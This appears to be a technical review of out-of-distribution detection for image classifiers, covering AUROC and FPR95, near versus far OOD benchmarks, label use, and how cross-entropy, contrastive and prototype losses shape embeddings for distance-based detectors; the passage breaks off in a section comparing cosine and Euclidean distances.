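# Feature representations and distance metrics for out-of-distribution detection, with and without training labels

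## What out-of-distribution detection is, and where labels enter it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs of a kind that a machine learning model's training data did not include. Inputs of the kind it did include are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because most models are built on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. An image classifier, for example, divides its probability among the classes it has, whatever the picture, so a classifier of dishes will label a selfie as some dish.

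Inputs can differ from the training data in their classes (semantic shift) or only in their appearance (covariate shift). Work on OOD detection mostly targets semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct label. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the wider field, uses a broader definition of OOD that includes breeds missing from a training set of cats and dogs.

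*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) starts from a system that distinguishes 26 common skin conditions in photographs. These conditions make up about 80% of the cases in its dataset. The other 20% are spread across many rare conditions, 199 of them in the benchmark, some with a single case. A classifier can't learn a condition from one case, and a clinic will also see conditions that no dataset contains. A plain 26-way classifier gives all of these one of its 26 names. A working detector would let the system abstain and pass the patient to a clinician.

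The maximum softmax probability baseline flags an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the classifier's highest class probability is low. It takes almost no extra computation, but Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) point out in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* that OOD inputs often get high probabilities too. Distance-based detectors instead measure how far an input lies from the training data.

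### From input to decision

Zhou and colleagues write such a detector as f(x) = g(h). An encoder turns the input x into a vector h, and a scoring function g turns h into a number. A researcher can replace either part and keep the other. In more detail, the steps are these:

1. The encoder, a neural network, maps the input to a vector called its embedding or feature vector. Most detectors read it from the layer just before the classifier's output. It has 512 entries in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and 6,144 in those of Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*.
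2. Some detectors divide the embedding by its own length, so that only its direction counts. This step, L2 normalization, is optional.
3. The embeddings of the training data serve as the reference set. A nearest-neighbour detector stores all of them. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the data vary along it, stores only means and covariances.
4. The detector computes the distance from the new embedding to the reference set. That distance is the OOD score.
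5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input as OOD.

The threshold can be set without OOD examples. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) set aside part of the ID data as a calibration set, score it, and put the threshold where a chosen share of it passes, usually 95%. For the skin classifier, about one patient in twenty with a common condition would then go to a clinician unnecessarily. How many of the rare conditions the detector catches depends on the embedding and the distance, and cannot be measured from ID data alone.

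### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers evaluate a detector by treating a second dataset as OOD and comparing its scores with those of held-out ID data. Nearly every paper reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly drawn ID input. Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD inputs score 4, 5 and 8. The OOD input has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, all except 4 against 6 and 5 against 6, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

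FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. For example, if twenty ID inputs score 1 through 20, a detector that accepts scores below 19.5 accepts nineteen of them, or 95%. Suppose fifteen of twenty OOD inputs score above 20 and the other five score 3.5, 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 and 18.5. The detector accepts those five, so FPR95 is 25%.

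FPR95, short for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, can refer to two different quantities. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID inputs as the positives and others treat OOD inputs that way. Sun and colleagues take ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues take OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, catching nineteen of the twenty OOD inputs means lowering the threshold to just under 12.5. With the same scores, the detector then flags the eight ID inputs from 13 to 20, so this FPR95 is 40%. AUROC does not change when the positive class is switched, provided the sign of the score is switched too.

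A high AUROC can also mislead if the detector was built using OOD data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a linear rule to the embeddings of ID and OOD images. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as ID data, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.945 on new images from the OOD dataset it was fitted on. On an OOD dataset left out of the fitting, it reached only 0.747, while a distance-based score fitted without OOD data reached 0.808. Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing one particular dataset. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem, so the objection is to more flexible fits.

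### Far, near and adjacent

An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which pair of datasets it was measured on. Three image datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in 100 other classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of digits on houses.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the standard far-OOD pair because the images differ in subject, texture, colour and layout. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD pair because both consist of photographs of distinct objects. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. This distinction does not work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles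 one of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues group the OOD datasets by how difficult they are for existing detectors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines near and far by distance in feature space, so a dataset could be near for one encoder and far for another.

Winkens and colleagues proposed a number in place of these judgements, the confusion log probability (CLP). They train several classifiers on the ID and OOD datasets together, with all the classes of both. For a held-out OOD image x, let c_k(x) be the average probability that the classifiers assign to class k. Then

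$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}}\ \sum_{k\in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right),$$

where D_test is the set of OOD test images and C_in the set of ID classes. It is the logarithm of the probability that lands, on average, on the wrong side of the border. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the CIFAR-100 class "leopard" has a CLP of −1.93. Taking the logarithm as natural, about 14.5% of the probability goes to CIFAR-10 classes, which include cat and dog. For "oak tree" the CLP is −5.34, or about 0.5%.

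| ID data | OOD data | CLP, lowest to highest OOD class | Label in Winkens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | near |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | near and far |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | far |

So the usual "near" pair is a mixture, and swapping the two datasets changes the task. CLP requires labelled OOD data, so it is useful for building benchmarks but not as a detector. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) computes CLP per ID class instead of per OOD class, so its range for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, −4.80 to −3.53, is not comparable with the one in the table.

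Far-OOD images can be harder to detect than near-OOD images, depending on the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, each with one threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. ODIN, which uses class probabilities, accepted 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set of object photographs, but 51% of those from SVHN, a far-OOD set. SNGP, whose encoder is designed to preserve distances between inputs, accepted 14% and 5%, respectively.

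Held-out classes from a single dataset are even closer to the ID data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) call this adjacent OOD in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. They pick a quarter of the classes at random, treat them as OOD, and keep the rest as ID data. One of their datasets has seven facial expressions, so the same person's face can appear in both the ID and OOD data, differing only in expression. Another has 196 car models. On both, detectors trained without labels or outside data scored between 0.46 and 0.55 AUROC, close to guessing. The paper presents the task as new to OOD research, though similar setups already existed. Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with nearly the same goal, had used six of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset as known classes and the other four as unknown. The skin benchmark also draws its rare conditions from the same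 collection as its common ones.

This kind of split is easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the AUROC on a document benchmark was 0.326 because the training data included the class designated OOD. When that class was held out, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Labels in training and labels in scoring

A detector can use the class labels of the ID data at two points. The encoder may learn from them, as in ordinary classifier training. The scoring function may also use them, for example to compute a mean for each class and take the distance to the closest one. These choices are independent, so a detector can measure distance to the training set as a whole with an encoder trained on labels, or distance to class means with an encoder trained without them. Neither step uses the label of the test input.

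| | Labels in scoring | No labels in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in training | Winkens and colleagues: classification plus contrastive training; one Gaussian per class | Sun and colleagues: classifier or supervised contrastive encoder; distance to the k-th nearest training embedding of any class |
| No labels in training | Keshtmand and colleagues: MoCo encoder; Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian per class | Sehwag and colleagues, SSD: SimCLR encoder; Mahalanobis distance to a single mean |

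Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matched inputs together and pushes others apart. SimCLR and MoCo do this without labels by matching two altered copies of the same image. Keshtmand and colleagues filled the lower left cell, which uses labels for scoring but not for training, to separate the effects of labels at each stage. The combination would otherwise seem odd, since anyone with labels for scoring could also have trained on them.

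Even specialists lose track of the distinction. Sehwag and colleagues also built SSD+, which trains the encoder with labels but scores against a single cluster, because this worked better than using the labels again for scoring. SSD+ therefore belongs in the upper right cell. Sun and colleagues, who use it as their main comparison, describe it as fitting one Gaussian per class, which would put it in the upper left.

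Papers use "unsupervised" in different senses. Sehwag and colleagues use it for OOD detection without class labels of the ID data. Zhou and colleagues use it for training without OOD examples, and their method uses class labels in both the training loss and the Mahalanobis score. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who applies one definition to the other paper will misread its results. The ambiguity persists in *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for text classification, which calls detection "supervised" when the training data include labelled OOD examples. Yang and colleagues note that "self-supervised" is not much clearer, since some methods under that name use ID labels or train on OOD data. It is better to state separately whether a method uses class labels in training, whether it uses them in scoring, and whether it uses any OOD examples.

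Detectors that use labels at the same points can still perform very differently. With no labels at either point, Sehwag and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.996 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Keshtmand and colleagues report 0.574. The two set-ups differ in the contrastive method, the layer that supplies the embedding, and the score. For the lower figure, the score is a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely training embeddings are packed around the test point. When Keshtmand and colleagues kept their encoder but switched to a Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian per class, the AUROC rose to 0.908. Because this switch changed the distance and introduced labels at the same time, it is unclear which was responsible for the improvement. The remaining question is which pairings of embedding and distance work in each cell of the table, and why.

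## How the training objective shapes the embedding space

A distance metric can only measure differences that the encoder preserves, so which representations and metrics work well together depends first on how the encoder was trained. Most encoders in this literature are trained with cross-entropy, contrastive learning without labels (SimCLR or MoCo), or supervised contrastive learning (SupCon). All three losses compare an input's vector with a set of candidates, turn the similarities into probabilities, and penalize a low probability for the correct candidate. They differ in which candidates they use.

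### Cross-entropy

A classifier adds one linear layer to the encoder, with a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each of the C classes. For an embedding h with label y, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(w_y^\top h + b_y)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(w_c^\top h + b_c)}.$$

Training lowers this loss by moving h towards the weight vector of its own class and away from those of the other classes. The loss never compares two images, so images of one class end up near each other only because their embeddings move towards the same weight vector.

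Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so with C classes, at most C − 1 directions of the embedding affect the loss. For ten classes and an embedding with 512 entries, that is 9 directions. The loss is the same whether the encoder keeps or discards information in the other 503. Winkens and colleagues give an example using points in a plane, where the first coordinate alone separates two classes. A network trained only to classify the points became insensitive to the second coordinate. It therefore treated points that were unusual only in that coordinate as normal, and AUROC was 0.67, compared with 1.00 when contrastive training was added.

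With real images, whether a useful feature survives training seems to depend partly on luck. Winkens and colleagues trained each network five times and recorded each CIFAR-100 image's OOD score as a percentile among the CIFAR-10 test images. Across runs of plain cross-entropy training, the standard deviation of an image's percentile averaged 20.7 points.

### Contrastive losses without labels

SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and similar changes. A small network after the encoder, the projection head, maps each view to a vector z, often with 128 entries. For view i, whose partner from the same image is p(i), the loss is

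$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_{p(i)})/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant called the temperature. The numerator pulls the two views of an image together. The denominator pushes view i away from the other 2N − 2 views, including views of other images from its own class. A low temperature concentrates this push on the closest wrong candidates. At τ = 0.1, a view with similarity 0.9 counts about 55 times as much in the sum as one with similarity 0.5. At τ = 0.07, it counts about 300 times as much.

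MoCo draws the wrong candidates from a queue of vectors from earlier batches instead of relying on a very large batch. The queue holds 4,096 vectors in the experiments of Keshtmand and colleagues. A second encoder produces these vectors, and its weights change slowly to keep old and new entries comparable. At each step, they become 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times the main encoder's. The loss is the same as above, with the queue in the denominator.

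An encoder trained this way must give nearly the same vector to two views of a photograph that differ in crop, colour and blur, so it can discard whatever those alterations change. It has to keep enough of the rest to tell one photograph from another, including the background and the animal's pose, even if they have nothing to do with the class.

Detection also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. The loss shapes the projection head's output most strongly, so most detectors use the output of the encoder before it. Keshtmand and colleagues instead apply both the loss and the detector directly to the encoder's 128-dimensional output.

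### Supervised contrastive learning

SupCon keeps the comparison between images but changes which of them match. Let P(i) be the other members of the batch that have the same label as input i. With all vectors scaled to length one, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) pulls every pair of same-class images together in the embedding space and pushes different classes apart. Like cross-entropy, it lets the encoder discard detail that does not separate the classes, such as the breed of a dog when the label is "dog". SupCon also penalizes keeping that detail, because two dog images with different vectors raise the loss even if the difference lies in a direction that does not affect a linear classifier's output.

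### Training with both kinds of loss

Winkens and colleagues wanted one embedding to combine the class structure of supervised training with the detail of contrastive training. They attached a projection head for SimCLR's contrastive loss and a linear classifier to a wide ResNet-50. They first trained with only the contrastive loss for many epochs (passes through the data), then ran a shorter stage that minimized the contrastive loss plus a weighted cross-entropy loss.

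The cross-entropy part used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. With a target of exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class grows, so training continues to push the embeddings outwards. Smoothing removes this effect, and each class forms a tighter cluster. Tighter clusters suit the detector, which fits one Gaussian to each class and uses the highest density as its score.

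The results separate the two ingredients:

| Training | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| With label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| With contrastive training | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
| With both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

The columns give AUROC, with the ID dataset named first. Label smoothing alone, a one-line change to the loss, improved AUROC about as much as contrastive training did. Smoothing draws the members of a class together in the embedding space, while the contrastive loss pushes them apart. Yet the combination beat either one alone on all three dataset pairs, so tight classes and retained detail do not simply trade off against each other. The combination also reduced the variation between runs from 20.7 points to 10.6.

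Contrastive training helped most with the hardest images. It raised AUROC by 18 points on CIFAR-100 images with a confusion log probability above −5, those most easily mistaken for CIFAR-10 classes. But the network, which had learned the classes "automobile" and "truck", still classified pickup trucks and buses as in-distribution.

### Measuring the spaces

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, checked whether the losses produce the clusters that their formulas suggest. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, SimCLR and SupCon. Their first measure, global separation, compares the distances within a class c with the distances to the nearest other class c′:

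$$GS_c = \frac{P_{c,c'} - P_{c,c}}{\max(P_{c,c'},\,P_{c,c})}.$$

Here P stands for the smallest pairwise distances, up to a chosen share of the total. If the typical distance is 0.2 within the class and 0.8 to its neighbour, global separation is 0.75. A negative value means that the typical distance within the class is larger than the typical distance to its neighbour.

Global separation was below zero before training and rose steadily under both cross-entropy and SupCon, faster and further under SupCon. Cross-entropy produced well-defined clusters even without a contrastive term. Under SimCLR, separation improved briefly at the start and then hardly changed, and the classes overlapped. Cats and dogs formed the worst clusters under every loss.

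Even where classes overlap, the embeddings could still form clusters of another kind, such as images with similar backgrounds. To look for such clusters, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran k-means, which groups nearby points without using labels, and computed each group's purity, the share of its members that belong to its most common class. With ten groups, purity was about 90% for SupCon, so the groups nearly reproduced the ten classes.

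Even the SupCon clusters differ in size. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest, where a cluster's radius is the cosine distance from its centre that covers 95% of its training images. A single threshold on the distance from the nearest centre will therefore be too lenient around tight classes or too strict around loose ones.

Keshtmand and colleagues measured how many directions an embedding space uses. They compute the singular values of the training embeddings, which give the spread along each of D perpendicular directions, and rescale them to sum to one. Spectral decay ρ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from an even spread to these values $s_d$:

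$$\rho = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{1/D}{s_d}.$$

A low ρ means that many directions carry substantial variation. With two directions, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give ρ = 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give ρ = 0.51. MoCo had the lowest ρ on every dataset, as its loss would suggest. SupCon had a lower ρ than cross-entropy on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which is less obvious because SupCon penalizes differences within a class. Variation in many directions is not enough for good detection, since MoCo was also the weakest of the three at near-OOD detection.

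For their second measure, they fitted a Gaussian to each class and another to the whole dataset, then computed the KL divergence from the overall distribution to each class distribution. For CIFAR-10, the result was 44 for MoCo and 194 for SupCon. The paper calls these expected values, but its formula sums over the classes without dividing by their number, so the averages per class are about 4.4 and 19.4. For CIFAR-100, the totals were 97 and 1,604, or about 1 and 16 per class. This means a typical CIFAR-100 class in the MoCo space is spread out almost like the whole dataset. An OOD image that looks broadly like the dataset therefore has no distinct class region to fall outside of.

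The same paper predicted that OOD images would most often be assigned to the classes that most resemble the overall distribution. One sentence in its results mistakenly says the findings support the reverse, that *dissimilar* classes attract OOD images. The data support the original prediction, since the classifiers gave OOD images lower probabilities for classes that diverged more from the overall distribution.

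### Neural collapse

Supervised training can go well beyond separating the classes. If it continues long after the classifier has stopped making errors on the training set, the embeddings approach an arrangement that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 as neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026), which builds a detector on it, lists four properties:

1. Variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training image's vector approaches its class mean.
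2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. The cosine between any two means is −1/(C − 1), an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

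Full collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* notes that the trend appears earlier, across many architectures. Ordinary classifiers are therefore partly collapsed.

In the limit, a training image's embedding encodes only its class. Whether this helps a detector depends on where OOD images land, which the four properties do not determine. If OOD images scatter between the class means, the tight clusters make them easy to detect. But if the encoder has discarded the features that distinguish foxes from dogs, it maps foxes onto the dog mean, and no distance metric can separate the two.

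Researchers disagree about whether this geometry helps OOD detection. *BootOOD* (2025) treats collapse as an advantage because it gives the embeddings of all classes similar lengths, so an OOD input with a different length can stand out. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse makes detectors miss very simple OOD inputs because it squeezes most of the variation into a few directions. Two papers also disagree about what an earlier study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus found. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the study showed that near-collapsed embeddings harm detection and that L2 normalization partly reduces this harm. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) cites it as showing that L2 normalization improves detection by causing collapse. The study's title favours the second reading,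 since it links neural collapse and L2 normalization with "improved" detection.

### Enforcing compact, well-spaced classes

Several methods train for this geometry directly. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that SupCon leaves too little room between classes. In a SupCon space trained on CIFAR-10, they measured an average angle of only 29.86 degrees between ID and OOD embeddings. Their method, CIDER, gives each class a prototype μ, a vector of length one that follows a moving average of the class's embeddings. Training minimizes the sum of a dispersion loss and a weighted compactness loss:

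$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log\Bigl(\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{\exp(\mu_c^\top\mu_k/\tau)}{C-1}\Bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top\mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}$$

The compactness loss is cross-entropy with prototypes in place of weight vectors. Every vector has length one, so an embedding can lower the loss only by turning towards its prototype. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. Ming and colleagues consider this the crucial part, arguing that OOD images tend to fall between classes. An image of a fox, for example, falls between cats and dogs, so moving those two classes apart leaves it further from both.

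A theorem by Zou, Wan and colleagues in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* states that the false positive rate of a distance-based detector is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between class means. The theorem is best read as a design guide, since the ratio does not depend on where OOD inputs land. If the encoder maps an OOD image onto a class prototype, the detector accepts it as ID however tight the clusters are.

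Their method, DHE, computes the prototypes before training the encoder and then holds them fixed. It aims for the simplex arrangement of neural collapse, which the paper derives by maximizing the sum of squared distances between prototypes. Maximizing that sum doesn't guarantee a simplex, because four prototypes also reach the maximum when two coincide at one pole and two at the opposite pole. DHE avoids this in practice because its loss drives every pair of prototypes towards the same cosine. Fixing the prototypes in advance also makes training faster, at about 50 seconds per epoch against 131 for CIDER. However, the exact simplex for C classes needs C − 1 dimensions, so a 128-dimensional embedding is large enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet.

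Using one prototype per class still treats every class as a single round cluster. PALM, a successor to CIDER, uses several prototypes per class. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that prototypes of different classes could coincide when each class had six. They counted 55 such pairs on CIFAR-100, including leopard with tiger and rose with tulip. Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class and adjusts the distance according to the quality of the class's prototypes.

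All three papers report results for a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 as ID data, averaged over the same five OOD datasets:

| Source | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | SupCon, nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 0.861 |
| | CIDER | 46.9% | 0.877 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIDER | 48.9% | 0.874 |
| | DHE | 43.5% | 0.878 |
| Peng and colleagues | CIDER | 47.0% | 0.872 |
| | PALM | 33.4% | 0.925 |
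| | APEX | 29.3% | 0.929 |

The early gains look much larger in FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, than in AUROC. DHE lowers CIDER's FPR95 by five points but barely changes its AUROC, which suggests that it improves the ranking mainly around the 95% threshold. Averages also obscure failures such as CIDER's on Places365, a set of scenes, where its AUROC was 0.734, compared with 0.776 for SupCon with nearest neighbours.

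The largest change in the table comes from using several prototypes per class instead of one, which relaxes compactness. The finer adjustments in APEX matter less. Before the change to the distance, its FPR95 was 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. When Peng and colleagues randomly shuffled the chosen numbers of prototypes among the classes, FPR95 was 30.8%. APEX also chooses the number of prototypes for each class using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, so it doesn't rely on the ID data alone.

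The five OOD datasets in the table are mostly far from CIFAR-100. On near-OOD data, Peng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.772 for CIDER, below the 0.790 of SupCon with nearest neighbours. PALM reached 0.798 and APEX 0.810. These results are consistent with the idea that forcing a class into one tight cluster removes detail that near-OOD detection needs, and that using several prototypes preserves some of it. However, the methods do not all use the same distance, so the embedding may not explain all of the difference.

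Compactness can be defined without classes. Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2023), in *No Shifted Augmentations*, study self-supervised training without labels and argue that outliers are easier to isolate when the ID data as a whole occupy a compact region.

### The case against CenterLoss

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that tightening the classes made detection worse. The study concerns CenterLoss, which adds a penalty to cross-entropy for the squared distance between each embedding and the centre $m_y$ of its class:

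$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert h - m_y\rVert^2.$$

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.01 and again with α = 0. The detector combines features from a middle and a late layer, applies L2 normalization, and computes a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small network merges this distance, a cosine similarity, and the classifier's uncertainty into one score.

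| OOD data | With CenterLoss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes unlike CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average AUROC | 0.937 | 0.948 |

The difference goes in the same direction on all three datasets, but the evidence is limited. Ray ran the version without CenterLoss from only one random start, and it scored 0.948. The version with CenterLoss, run from five random starts, averaged 0.934 with a standard deviation of 0.0085, and its best run scored 0.945. The single run without CenterLoss beat all five, which suggests that removing CenterLoss helps, but the gap is small enough that a few more runs could close it.

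The set-up also makes it hard to attribute the difference to the embedding. The small network that produces the final score trains on 5,000 SVHN images and on noise, so two of the three test sets resemble its training data. Ray's separate Mahalanobis baseline, on an ordinary classifier, averages only 0.679 and scores 0.607 on SVHN, where the cross-entropy baseline of Winkens and colleagues scored 0.967 with a similar distance. Ray's baseline was probably faulty, so it is weak evidence of how the full method compares with others. The text also incorrectly describes a drop on SVHN from 0.916 to 0.891 when the small network trains on noise alone. The 0.891 is the CIFAR-100 result, and the SVHN score rose to 0.922.

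Ray suggests two explanations. One is that CenterLoss squeezes the gaps between classes, where OOD images would otherwise stand out. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own measure of compactness, which rose from 2.5 to 7.5 under CenterLoss. If that measure is the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, as a figure caption indicates, the gaps tripled relative to the size of the clusters. The other explanation is that very tight clusters distort the covariance on which the Mahalanobis distance depends. That can happen but isn't inevitable. Zou and colleagues also scored their compact DHE embeddings with a Mahalanobis distance and got an AUROC of 0.890, slightly higher than with nearest neighbours.

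### Can the two sides be reconciled?

The earlier gain from label smoothing in Winkens and colleagues and the later drop from CenterLoss were measured against different baselines. Ray's procedure already uses label smoothing, which tightens the classes, so the experiment compares tight clusters with even tighter ones. Both results could be real if the best degree of compactness lies somewhere in between. CenterLoss only pulls each class inwards, whereas CIDER and DHE also control the spacing between classes, and Ming and colleagues attribute their gain mainly to the spacing.

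Compactness may also help in one layer and do harm in another. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77), but their embeddings tended to be less useful for classifying other datasets (a correlation of −0.60).

They then built a network that separates the two roles. In the encoder, an extra loss term preserves variety by pushing each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. Two projection layers follow the encoder, and their weights are frozen in a simplex arrangement, which encourages collapse. Detection was better at the projection, where FPR95 averaged over eight OOD datasets was 65.1%, compared with 87.6% at the encoder. An ordinary VGG17 had an FPR95 of 94.9%. Transfer was better at the encoder, with an error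 rate of 41.9%, compared with 66.4% at the projection. Variety in the encoder did not hurt detection at the projection, where FPR95 was slightly worse without the extra loss term, at 67.5%.

This fits the joint training of Winkens and colleagues, where a varied representation and tight classes also worked best together. But tightness alone does not explain the improvement. Harun and colleagues measure within-class variation relative to the spread between classes, so lower values mean stronger collapse. A one-layer projection scored 0.375, slightly more collapsed than the two-layer version at 0.393, yet its FPR95 was 87.4%. A wider version was even more collapsed, at 0.320, and had an FPR95 of 69.7%. The two-layer version had the most evenly spaced class means of the three, which again suggests that spacing matters. In a small vision transformer, the method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2%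 even though the classes became slightly less compact.

These experiments use the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's outputs rather than from a distance, so they support the argument about distance-based detectors only indirectly. A direct test would vary the strength of the inward pull across several random initializations while holding the class spacing, layer and distance metric fixed. It should include near-OOD data, on which CIDER, with its single prototype per class, performed worse than plain SupCon.

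## Cosine, Euclidean and nearest-neighbour distances, and the length of a vector

Once the encoder is fixed, a detector still needs a way to measure how far a new embedding lies from the training embeddings. The simplest measures treat every direction of the embedding space alike, whereas the Mahalanobis distance rescales each one. The simple measures differ in how many training embeddings they use to compute the score and in whether they take a vector's length into account.

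The Euclidean distance between two embeddings u and v is the length of the straight line between them, and cosine similarity depends only on the angle:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_d (u_d-v_d)^2},\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Because cosine measures similarity, a low value suggests that an input is OOD.

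Both formulas compare two vectors, but a detector has to compare one vector with thousands. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance sorts the training embeddings by their distance from the test embedding and takes the k-th smallest. With k = 1, a single stray training image can make an OOD input beside it look familiar. A larger k requires a whole group of training images nearby. A kernel density estimate instead adds up a contribution from every training embedding $h_i$, which fades with distance:

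$$\hat p(h)\propto\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right).$$

Here b is the bandwidth. With b = 0.5, a training embedding at distance 0.2 contributes 0.92 and one at distance 1 contributes 0.14. The kNN distance fixes the number of neighbours and measures the radius that contains them, so it adapts to sparse and dense regions, whereas the kernel estimate uses one bandwidth everywhere.

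These scores need labels only if the detector first groups the training data by class, for example to find the nearest class mean. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) points out that density scores on embeddings also need no classifier at test time. Scores such as ODIN and energy do need one, so they cannot work directly with an encoder trained without labels.

| Score | What the detector stores | Does length count? | Labels in scoring |
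|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean | one mean per class | yes | yes |
| Euclidean kNN distance | all training embeddings | yes, unless normalized | no |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training embedding | all training embeddings | no | no |
| Kernel density estimate | all training embeddings | yes, unless normalized | no |

### When the two distances agree

Expanding the square of the Euclidean distance gives

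$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,u^\top v.$$

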